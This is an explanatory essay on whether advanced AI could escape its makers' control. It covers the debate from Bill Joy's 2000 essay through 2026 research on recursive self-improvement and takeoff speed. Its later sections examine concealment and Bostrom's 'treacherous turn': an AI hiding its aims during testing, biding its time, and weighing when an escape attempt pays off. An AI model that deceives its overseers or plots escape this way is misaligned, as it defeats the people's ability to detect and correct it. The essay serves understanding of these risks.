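# Could advanced AI escape control before its makers notice, and how realistic are the doom scenarios of fiction?

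## The argument as it stood in the early 2000s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines perform mental tasks such as recognising a face, planning a route, proving a theorem or holding a conversation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Playwrights and novelists have written about it for a century, and around 2000 engineers began to argue about it publicly. They disagreed about whether it could happen and, in particular, whether the builders of a dangerous system would notice the danger in time to act.

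That disagreement contains three questions: whether an AI would act against its makers' wishes, whether the makers would recognise this in time, and whether they could still stop it. The takeover familiar from films requires a bad answer to all three, so a sceptic needs a good answer to only one. Some sceptics have argued that machines have no wishes of their own, others that engineers would notice the danger in advance, and others that somebody can always switch the machine off. It matters which argument a given writer is using, because new evidence can refute one without affecting the others.

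A made-up case helps define four terms. Suppose a program starts copying itself to other computers on the 1st of the month. On the 4th an engineer sees an odd log entry and thinks little of it. On the 9th she understands what it means. By the 20th there would be too many copies to remove. The log entry is a *warning sign*, an observable event that shows a danger while there is still time to act. *Recognition* comes on the 9th, when a person able to act understands the sign. The *detection delay*, from the start of the unwanted behaviour to its recognition, is eight days. The *warning time*, from the first noticeable sign to the point at which nobody can stop the danger, is sixteen days, five of which pass before the engineer understands the entry.

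*Superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff leaves little warning time. Two other terms are more recent. An *agent* is an AI model that has tools and pursues a task over many steps with little human input. A *test environment* is a computer system, meant to be closed off from the outside world, where developers try out a model. A *scenario* is a specific story of how events could unfold, made of several steps that must all occur. A critic can refute a scenario by showing that one step would fail, but the danger may remain, because other events could lead to the same outcome.

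### Bill Joy's essay of April 2000

The public argument grew quickly after *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) could make humans an endangered species. Such warnings were old, but Markoff (2000) pointed out in a news report that they had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, by contrast, was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had developed an early version of the Unix operating system and had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, observed that summer that the article was getting "a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy.

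Joy said his alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book on intelligent machines. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but thought his reasoning needed an answer. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. People let them make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for anyone to follow. This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

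That story has no rebellion, and nothing in it visibly goes wrong. Joy took it to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, along with Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots. Hillis replied, with a calm that surprised Joy, that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. If Kaczynski is right, people would lose control through this same process of getting used to each change.

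Joy's own case centers on self-replication. A bomb goes off only once, but one robot, microbe or molecular machine can make many more. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could copy themselves out of control, but he considered the harm modest, at worst a disabled machine or network. He feared the same process in the physical world. He also thought the new technologies would be within reach of small groups and even individuals because they would require only knowledge, whereas the weapons of the 20th century had required rare materials, protected information or large installations.

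The argument also relied on the speed of progress in computing. Moore's law is the observation that the computing power of chips doubles every eighteen months to two years. Joy had expected it to hit physical limits around 2010, until progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, on his estimate, engineers would build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That figure assumes a doubling every eighteen months, or twenty doublings in thirty years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of only about 33,000. Joy concluded that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species" that makes evolved copies of itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the writers who had alarmed him, predicted in *Rise of the Robots* that robot brains would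 begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades later than Joy's date.

Joy wrote that a breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly, as news of the first cloned mammal had. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the final step had been large and hard, and everyone involved knew they were approaching it.

Joy thought that researchers were badly placed to see a loss of control coming. In his view, scientists and engineers in "the rapture of discovery" commonly fail to understand the consequences of what they invent, and each advance looks small and sensible. He counted himself among them. After decades of trying to make software reliable, he believed that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, and he had never felt, while designing processors, that he was working towards an intelligent machine.

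Joy's historical evidence was the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos had begun their work out of fear that Hitler would get the weapon first, but they continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joy suspected that this was mostly because of momentum. They also continued even though Edward Teller had once calculated that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, but Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, was still worried enough to arrange for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. After the war a plan for international control failed at the United Nations, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the arms race followed.

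Joy's comparison with the physicists is powerful, but it supports a different point from the one about rapture, because the physicists did notice the danger. They had calculated the risk to the atmosphere, some had asked whether to stop, and some had proposed a demonstration instead of an attack on a city. But they had no way to make the work stop. Joy's best historical case therefore bears on whether people can stop, and is rather weak evidence about whether they will notice the danger.

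He proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had considered and rejected defensive shields and emigration into space. As precedents he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct for scientists modeled on the Hippocratic oath, and engineers willing to blow the whistle even if it hurt them personally. He also recognized the main obstacle, which was that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. In an interview with Markoff, he doubted that anyone could rein in the commercial world.

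The essay describes separate dangers from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, though readers often take it as a single prophecy about robots. On genetic engineering, Joy mainly fears that someone will release, by accident or on purpose, an engineered plague that kills selectively. On nanotechnology, he fears "gray goo", a mass of molecular machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world, possibly after a simple laboratory accident. That disaster involves no mind that could deceive people or be bargained with. Only robots raise the question of an AI acting against its makers' wishes, and this is the least developed part of Joy's argument. He borrows Moravec's picture of a superior species that outcompetes humans for matter and energy, much as placental mammals from the north displaced the marsupials of South America. He does not explain how a particular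 robot would come to disobey, and he describes no robot that hides what it can do.

The first responses mostly argued that the scenario was unlikely. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but expressed "considerable cynicism" about whether a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes, if at all. It also raised the possibility that some undiscovered principle prevents a machine from becoming more intelligent than its inventor. Myhrvold's reply addresses why people make such warnings, but a frightened person can still be right. The Register's doubt about the state of AI was a better objection, and a roboticist soon gave it a more interesting form.

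### Rodney Brooks and the robots built one after another

Reporters kept asking Rodney Brooks, director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founder of the company iRobot, whether clever robots would take over. In *Flesh, robots and God*, a 2002 Salon interview about his new book, the interviewer asked him this after having just watched *Westworld*, a film about a murderous amusement-park robot.

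Brooks answered that nobody would build a super-intelligent robot from scratch. Over the next twenty to forty years, engineers would build robots "incrementally, one after the other", and decide at each stage which traits they liked. If robots became uppity, people would put controls in them. When the interviewer asked about the other stock character, the fiendish genius who makes a monster alone, Brooks compared this to somebody building a 747 in his backyard.

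In the interview, Brooks expected people to put more and more technology into their bodies, becoming more like robots as robots became more intelligent. He could not tell where this would lead, but he was sure that it would not "jump up and surprise us", because people would make the decisions along the way. Brooks (2000) had already written in *People are Morphing into Machines* that a takeover will never happen, since there will be no unmodified people left for pure robots to take over from. Times Higher Education's *Now monkeys control robots* (2002), a review of the book, took its clear message to be that the future lay with cyborgs rather than robots.

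In Time's *Will Robots Rise Up And Demand Their Rights?*, Brooks wrote that a robot that really wants something must in principle be possible, since humans are machines too. His reassurance relies on the makers' watchfulness rather than on machines being unable to have purposes, and it depends on three premises that he did not spell out.

One assumption is that small steps in engineering produce small steps in behaviour. Brooks himself gives a counterexample in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not very different from a chess program of the mid-1960s. The old program examined a few hundred positions per second and Deep Blue examined 200 million, an increase not far from the factor of a million that Joy expected of computers in general. Yet Kasparov said that the machine played as though it had a plan. Brooks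 writes that computing power alone can bring such "sudden qualitative changes", but he doubts that it would be enough to produce real intelligence. He bets that biology still holds some undiscovered principle, which he calls "the juice". If he is right, faster chips are less likely to cause a surprise, but a new idea is, if anything, more likely to, because someone could discover the principle suddenly.

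Brooks's argument also depends on makers who pay attention and are free to act on what they notice. He writes "we" as if engineers, companies, customers and governments were one careful person, but Joy's complaint was that they compete. Choosing traits people like also offers no protection against Kaczynski's slide into dependence, because that dependence comes entirely from traits people like. Brooks's book describes students in his laboratory who worked in the same room as Kismet, a robot head with facial expressions, and stopped noticing it while they were deep in their own tasks. They became uneasy when it ran a calibration routine and its eyes suddenly moved like a machine's. People notice when a familiar thing behaves strangely, but a fault that leaves the familiar behaviour intact gives them much less to go on.

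The remaining premise is that makers can see faults while they are still easy to correct. Brooks reports a good test of this, in which Karl Sims bred simulated creatures by computer, scoring each one on how well it moved and letting the best reproduce. An early scoring rule measured motion over only a few seconds and did not penalise vertical movement, so very tall creatures scored well by falling over. Later creatures exploited an error in the simulated physics, pushing themselves along by beating their bodies with their own limbs. Nobody had designed either trick, so the makers had not chosen every trait. But Sims could see a creature topple, and he could change the rule. The case supports Brooks when the cheating is visible, but it gives him no answer for cheating that looks like success.

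The 747 comparison counts only against the lone genius scenario, because large companies do build 747s. Joy's worry about robots concerned an industry under commercial pressure, and the size of the project does not lessen that worry.

Twelve years later Brooks returned to the subject, after a series of public warnings from prominent people in technology who did not work on AI. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot* as earlier expressions of the same fear. He argued that a malevolent machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre people, and enough understanding of humans to outwit them. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances,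 could distinguish pictures of cats from other pictures but gave a machine no intentions. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by iRobot, which Brooks had since left, was perhaps the most independent robot on the market, and it did not know that humans exist. He thought it would take spectacular luck to produce an AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

Brooks had argued in 2002 that AI's makers would steer it, but by 2014 his argument was that there was nothing yet to steer. He had a fair point against Joy's reasoning from Moore's law. Aircraft had flown for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and although faster computers helped, the engineers mainly needed a better mathematical understanding of stalling. Brooks's argument about timing is weaker. He cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in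 which experts did no better than laymen, and concludes that "no one knows, they just guess", yet he then guesses that it will take centuries. He also assumes throughout that AI would have to be malicious to be dangerous, but Sims's creatures had no malice and still exploited the gap between what Sims measured and what he wanted.

### Brown and Duguid on what forecasters leave out

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid criticized the method behind Joy's forecast. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accuse both optimistic and pessimistic technology forecasters of tunnel vision. Such forecasters, they say, extrapolate from current technology and leave out everything that will resist it.

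The first example is the physicist R. M. Langer, who in 1940 promised homes and cars that would run on uranium and a society without classes or nations. He conceded that nobody had worked out any of it yet but called the remaining difficulties matters of detail. In 1974 experts still predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Costs, protest, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers had all held back construction, and a forecast that starts from physics includes none of these. An older example is Thomas Malthus, whose calculations implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and the food supply only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace.

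They then address Joy's fears about each technology in turn. Biotechnology had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian farmers, boycotts and lawsuits stopped much of it. Nanotechnology existed mainly as computer simulations, so fears about it went far beyond the known facts. Robots lacked learning, common sense and any social life. Software "bots" were good at tasks people do badly but inept at those people do well, so they complemented people rather than competing with them.

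Brown and Duguid most doubt Joy's "small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species. At a conference on humanoid robots at MIT in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and collectively answered zero. The rating is some evidence of professional opinion, but it came from the people whose attentiveness was in dispute.

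Their argument about self-replication is more durable. Anything that copies itself depends on its environment. Seaweed that overruns a coast needs a hospitable habitat without predators, a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own hosts, and an artificial replicator would at first depend on specialised surroundings that its makers control. People can therefore attack the surroundings instead of the organism, as they did when they improved sanitation. Computer users can disconnect from the network or shut down their machines. This gives a reason for optimism that makers could still stop a system, even if nobody had foreseen the danger.

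The social brake that Brown and Duguid describe needs time to work. In their most vivid case, the genetically modified maize StarLink, it worked only after the maize had got into the grain supply. Licensing StarLink had earned its maker less than a million dollars, while dealing with the contamination was costing hundreds of millions. Merchants can reject a carload of grain, but protest, litigation and new institutions take months or years, so they protect people only from dangers that give longer warning than that. Brown and Duguid explicitly refuse to encourage complacency, and they say that the dense ties between people and technology guarantee nothing.

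Like Joy, Brown and Duguid pictured the serious danger in 2000 as physical, though neither side made much of this agreement. Joy treated runaway software as a nuisance compared with runaway technology in the physical world. Brown and Duguid granted in a note that rich societies had become remarkably dependent on fragile networks, but set the matter aside on the grounds that a threat to computer networks is not a threat to the existence of humanity.

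### The film of 2004 and the plug

In *I, Robot*, released in July 2004, household robots obey a central computer that has decided to rule humans for their own protection. The film gave journalists a reason to ask researchers whether advanced AI could escape control. The answers in Popular Science's *Could Robots Take Over the World?* divide along the same lines as the earlier dispute, though in a lighter tone. The magazine pointed out that a robot must be able to make its own decisions to be useful, and that this ability also allows it to disobey.

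Tom Mitchell, a machine learning specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed "sanity checks", a complex body of laws, updated as often as necessary, that every command would have to pass before the robot carried it out. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, thought every solution so far was completely inadequate. He asked what would stop some intelligent robots from getting together and rewiring themselves so that the safeguards did not work. Rosalind Picard of MIT's Media Lab pointed out that nobody could yet build a machine as smart as a dog, and added that "we can always just pull the plug".

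Mitchell's checks work only if the makers can specify in advance what a bad command looks like, and Sims could not do that for walking. Russell asks whether a safeguard would hold against a machine clever enough to study it, leaving aside whether robots would want to rewire themselves. Picard's comparison with the dog was true in 2004 but is reassuring only while it remains true. Picard's other reassurance, that people can pull the plug, is meant to be permanent. Kaczynski's passage had already described how it might fail without any machine resisting, because people would become too dependent on the machines to turn them off.

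### What would have counted against each side

Part of Joy's case is easy to check because he gave a date. If computers became a million times as powerful by 2030 but no machine came near human intelligence, his inference from computing power to intelligent robots would be wrong. That would not affect his fears about engineered disease. His view of researchers would be wrong if those leading a field regularly recognised a danger early and voluntarily held back while competitors were gaining on them.

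Brooks would be wrong if a machine acquired an ability or habit that its makers had not chosen and that they recognised only after it had caused trouble outside the laboratory. That would take much less than a robot uprising. One clear case would show that faults can stay hidden, and repeated cases would suggest that makers are less attentive than he supposed. He would also be wrong if makers saw an unwelcome trait and kept it because the product sold. His 2014 claim would be wrong if, before 2044, an AI pursued goals with more persistence and understanding than a lizard.

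Brown and Duguid wrote, half in jest, that artificial life would remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it at least until robots or programs managed among themselves to enter a debate, survive a committee meeting, design a lab or reach an agreement. Their broader thesis would fail if a technology did irreversible damage faster than regulators, courts, customers and rival laboratories could respond.

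The absence of a catastrophe would not by itself show that Joy was wrong. Brown and Duguid remark that prophets of doom can defeat their own prophecies, because people heed the warning and act. To tell whether Joy was mistaken or his warning helped, someone would have to identify what people did differently because of him. Believers in the danger can also keep their view after a quiet decade, since it proves little about the next one. Detection delays are more informative, because anyone can measure them in accidents that people survive.

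## Arguments about speed, concealment and inattention

Brooks expected makers to correct their robots as they went along, and Joy doubted that they would, but neither explained in any detail how competent people could act too late. Other writers have described three ways this could happen. AI might improve so quickly that nobody has time to react. It might hide its aims until hiding no longer matters. Or its makers might have the evidence but fail to notice what it shows, which can happen even if the AI improves slowly and hides nothing.

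### The argument from speed

I. J. Good published the original version of this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he said little about how to make it docile.

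*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates the argument for an intelligence explosion as a feedback process in which AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers produce improvements together, and each round adds to the capacity for the next. The argument does not require the program that people often picture, one that rewrites its own code, and an explosion could begin while human researchers are still part of the process.

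In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought its arrival would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting that their earlier models had been inert and that they had only been adjusting some settings. He also doubted that makers could keep such a machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than they did, it would have almost two years of thinking time for each minute of theirs, and could use that time to devise helpful advice that happened to set it free.

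Ord credits the 2001 work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, with the term *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each atom that splits causes, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom to split, and it grows if the average is slightly more than one. To an onlooker, a reactor just below this threshold looks the same as one just above it. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, crossed the threshold with an average of 1.0006, and its output then doubled about every two minutes.

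Yudkowsky also argued that observers would misjudge an AI's progress because people treat the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as most of the scale of intelligence, when it may be a tiny part of it. An AI that improved at a steady rate would look stupid for a long time and then pass through the whole human range very quickly.

People usually handle a new risk by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out in 2002 that this method fails when the first accident kills everyone. His paper was about existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One of his examples was a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In 2003 he gave a better-known version, in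 which the machine's goal is to make paperclips. He also suggested that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last stage could be quick after a long wait.

### How growth slows, holds steady or runs away

None of these arguments shows that self-improvement would actually speed up. A machine could design a better successor and find that the next improvement was far harder. Economists and AI theorists describe the possibilities with one equation:

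dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is the AI's ability, dx/dt is the rate at which ability rises, and c is a positive constant. The exponent p measures how strongly current ability contributes to further improvement. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, c·x^(p−1), and the three cases follow from it.

If p is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord notes that ability still grows faster than linearly for any p between 0 and 1, and roughly as the square of time when p = ½.

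If p equals 1, the growth rate stays at c and ability grows exponentially, following x = x₀·e^(ct), where x₀ is the starting ability. Each doubling takes the same amount of time.

If p is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with ability and the doublings get shorter. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, or half as long when p = 2. Ord retells an example by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total never exceeds four years, so in theory ability becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

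Nobody expects AI's ability to reach infinity at a finite date, and Ord explains what would probably prevent this first. AI improves in steps, because each new system has to be ready before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, ability will remain finite at every date, however large each step is. Ord thinks growth would probably speed up while AI took over the work of slow human researchers, settle into a very fast exponential once machines did all of it, and finally level off.

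This refutes the version of the argument in which growth becomes infinite, but exponential growth would still put makers in trouble if it was fast enough.

### An illustration: how much warning a doubling time leaves

Suppose ability doubles every T, becomes noticeable as a danger at level N and makes the system unstoppable at level D. Starting the clock at N, ability after time t is N·2^(t/T). Setting this equal to D and solving for t gives

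warning time = T·log₂(D/N)

where log₂(D/N) is simply the number of doublings between the two levels. The makers are too late when the warning time is shorter than the detection delay plus the time they need to respond. (This assumes that the unwanted behaviour starts at the moment it becomes noticeable. If it starts earlier, only the part of the detection delay after that moment counts.)

If D/N is 8, which is three doublings, the makers have twelve months' warning with a doubling time of four months, and three weeks' warning with a doubling time of one week. An organisation that needs one month to understand a problem and two more to fix it would finish with nine months to spare in the slower case, but in the faster case it would run out of time before it understood the problem.

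The formula assumes p = 1. Other values of p change the warning even when the first doubling takes the same four months:

| Value of p | Length of each doubling | Warning time when D/N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.41 times the one before | about 17.7 months |
| 1 | the same as the one before | 12 months |
| 2 | half the one before | 7 months |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured N or D for a real system. Under the formula, though, tests that reveal the danger at half the previous level add only one doubling time to the warning, which is four months in the slower case and a week in the faster one. When growth is fast, makers gain more by slowing it or preparing the response in advance than by improving their tests.

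D can also change. Attacking a replicator's surroundings, which Brown and Duguid discuss, in effect raises D, because an intruder must be more capable to overrun a well-defended network.

### Hanson and Christiano on gradual takeoff

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or less, leaving the rest of the world far behind. Hanson thought this badly misread how innovation works. He argued that most progress comes from many small improvements, scattered across organisations that copy each other, trade and hire each other's staff. He also argued that a mind needs a vast stock of particular knowledge, which good design alone can't supply, and that people have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years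 without any one group outgrowing the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky replied that those earlier loops all passed through human brains, which stayed the same, whereas an AI that improved AI would change the thing doing the improving. He also cited the difference between chimpanzees and humans, where a fairly small change in brain design had enormous consequences. Hanson did not think that one case could support such a general conclusion.

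Hanson also expected rapid change. He had argued earlier that year in *IEEE Spectrum* that the world economy had twice jumped to a much faster rate of growth, first with farming and then with industry. Another jump of the same size would shorten its doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. In the illustration above, that would leave between three weeks and three months of warning. The two men mainly disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. If Hanson is right, rivals with comparable AI could help contain a dangerous system, and evidence of the danger would probably appear in many places. But the institutions that Brown and Duguid rely on would still have very little time to respond.

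Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more reassuring case in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy. He answered the chimpanzee example by noting that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas companies are trying very hard to produce useful AI and will not overlook large, easy gains.

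This seems right for products that companies sell, but less certain for systems they use internally, because those can improve before their effects show up in economic statistics. The takeoff also has to be slow compared with the time it takes to detect it, and the argument doesn't guarantee that. Christiano has become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, and quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

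### Where self-improvement stands in 2026

The feedback loop was hypothetical for most of this debate. AI companies now use AI for much of their own research and development, so economists have begun to estimate how strong the loop is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

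Their basic model has two loops. In the first, better algorithms make the next improvement either easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements faster. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself only if the combined effect is greater than 1, meaning that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first loop alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even a machine that could do all AI research might not cause one if returns diminished quickly enough or some other input ran short.

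They then put rough numbers into the condition, which they write as a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests. The remaining term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

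To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens that conclusion, but the effect per point has also been rising, so an average over the whole period could understate the present value. In a note by two of the paper's authors, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

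Anthropic has reported seeing no sustained doubling of its research pace. This fits the view that AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the process to sustain itself.

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers took a more urgent view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They write that AI could automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They calculate that once AI reaches the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers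 could run the equivalent of at least a few million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they expect the gap to narrow. Their case relies heavily on the return to research after full automation. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If it stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Twelve months of warning at today's pace would then shrink to about five weeks.

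The two papers come closer to contradicting each other than they first appear to, because the result from Cunningham and colleagues depends on the return to research, which is poorly measured. Their condition requires a gain of about 15% per index point if the return is 1, and about 13% if it is 1.2. If the return is 1.9, the required gain is only about 8%, slightly below their 9% estimate of the actual gain, so the condition is met. This does not mean that an explosion has begun, since the 9% is probably inflated and the estimates from three subfields may not hold for AI research as a whole.

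Other constraints could slow the process. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, better software alone may not be enough. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which is a generation time in Ord's sense. If every improvement required a three-month training run, a weekly doubling would require each new model to be about 8,000 times as capable as the last. But companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, which takes much less time.

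Diminishing returns slow progress less than one might expect. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough contributors work in parallel and share what they find. Millions of AI systems doing research would add many contributors, though they might duplicate one another's work.

AI progress could also accelerate in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely to happen first where a computer can check the answer, such as in programming and mathematics. Chan and colleagues note that such narrow progress could give society more time before AI surpassed people generally. It could still make AI harder to control, because breaking into computer systems is largely a programming skill.

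Several of the September paper's authors work for companies that are automating their research. That gives them access to information that outsiders lack, but also an interest in the technology seeming important. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts that progress is more likely to accelerate than to level off. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement.

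Ord finds a mathematical limit that is even harder to get around. Outside the simple power-law model, a finite stretch of data cannot show whether a process is heading for an explosion, because that depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has observed. The apparent shape of progress also depends on the scale used. Progress in computer chess looks linear in the usual ratings but exponential in the odds of winning. Researchers can work out in theory which conditions would produce runaway growth, but measurements taken beforehand can only make those conditions more or less plausible.

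### Concealment and the treacherous turn

A hidden danger can leave makers short of time even if AI improves slowly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that keeping an AI in a test environment and releasing it only if it behaves well would not ensure safety. He reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent AI would behave well during the test whatever its goals, because good behaviour would get it released. He used the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when an AI that has cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

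Concealment raises N in the illustration. If an AI can hide its aims until it is nearly unstoppable, D/N falls towards 1 and its logarithm towards zero, so a doubling time of four months gives hardly more warning than one of a week.

For the argument to hold, the AI must have aims that differ from its makers' and extend beyond its current task, since a system that aims only to finish that task gains nothing by waiting. It must understand that it is an AI under observation and that people would retrain it or switch it off if they knew its aims. It must be able to plan around this and hide its aims consistently. Those aims must also survive the training its makers carry out in the meantime.

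Waiting also makes sense only if it improves an AI's chance of escaping control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this chance is 1% today and would be 50% in a year. If there is a 90% chance that its makers will replace it before then with a model that has different aims, waiting gives it a 5% chance, which is still better than acting now. If the chance of replacement is 99%, waiting gives it only 0.5%, and it would do better to try today, while it is weak and its makers can learn from the attempt. An AI with the aims Bostrom describes would therefore not always bide its time. Waiting is less attractive when companies replace their models every few months, unless a model expects its successor to share its aims.

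In one version of Bostrom's story, the AI deceives no one. An AI whose goal is to please its owner might serve him well for years because that is the best method it has. When it becomes able to wire electrodes into the pleasure centres of his brain, it does that instead because it achieves the same goal more effectively. Its makers had never seen how it would act with that option available. Karl Sims's toppling creatures were a harmless example of a similar problem, since they scored well without doing what he wanted.

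The usual reply is that deception is a skill, so an AI would be capable of clumsy lies before perfect ones, and its makers would catch some of the clumsy ones. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, called this the "sordid stumble" in his 2015 response to the book. At first sight, the arithmetic supports him. If each test has only a 1% chance of exposing the deception, an AI has about a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 independent tests. Companies can run far more than 500 tests, on as many copies of the AI as they like.

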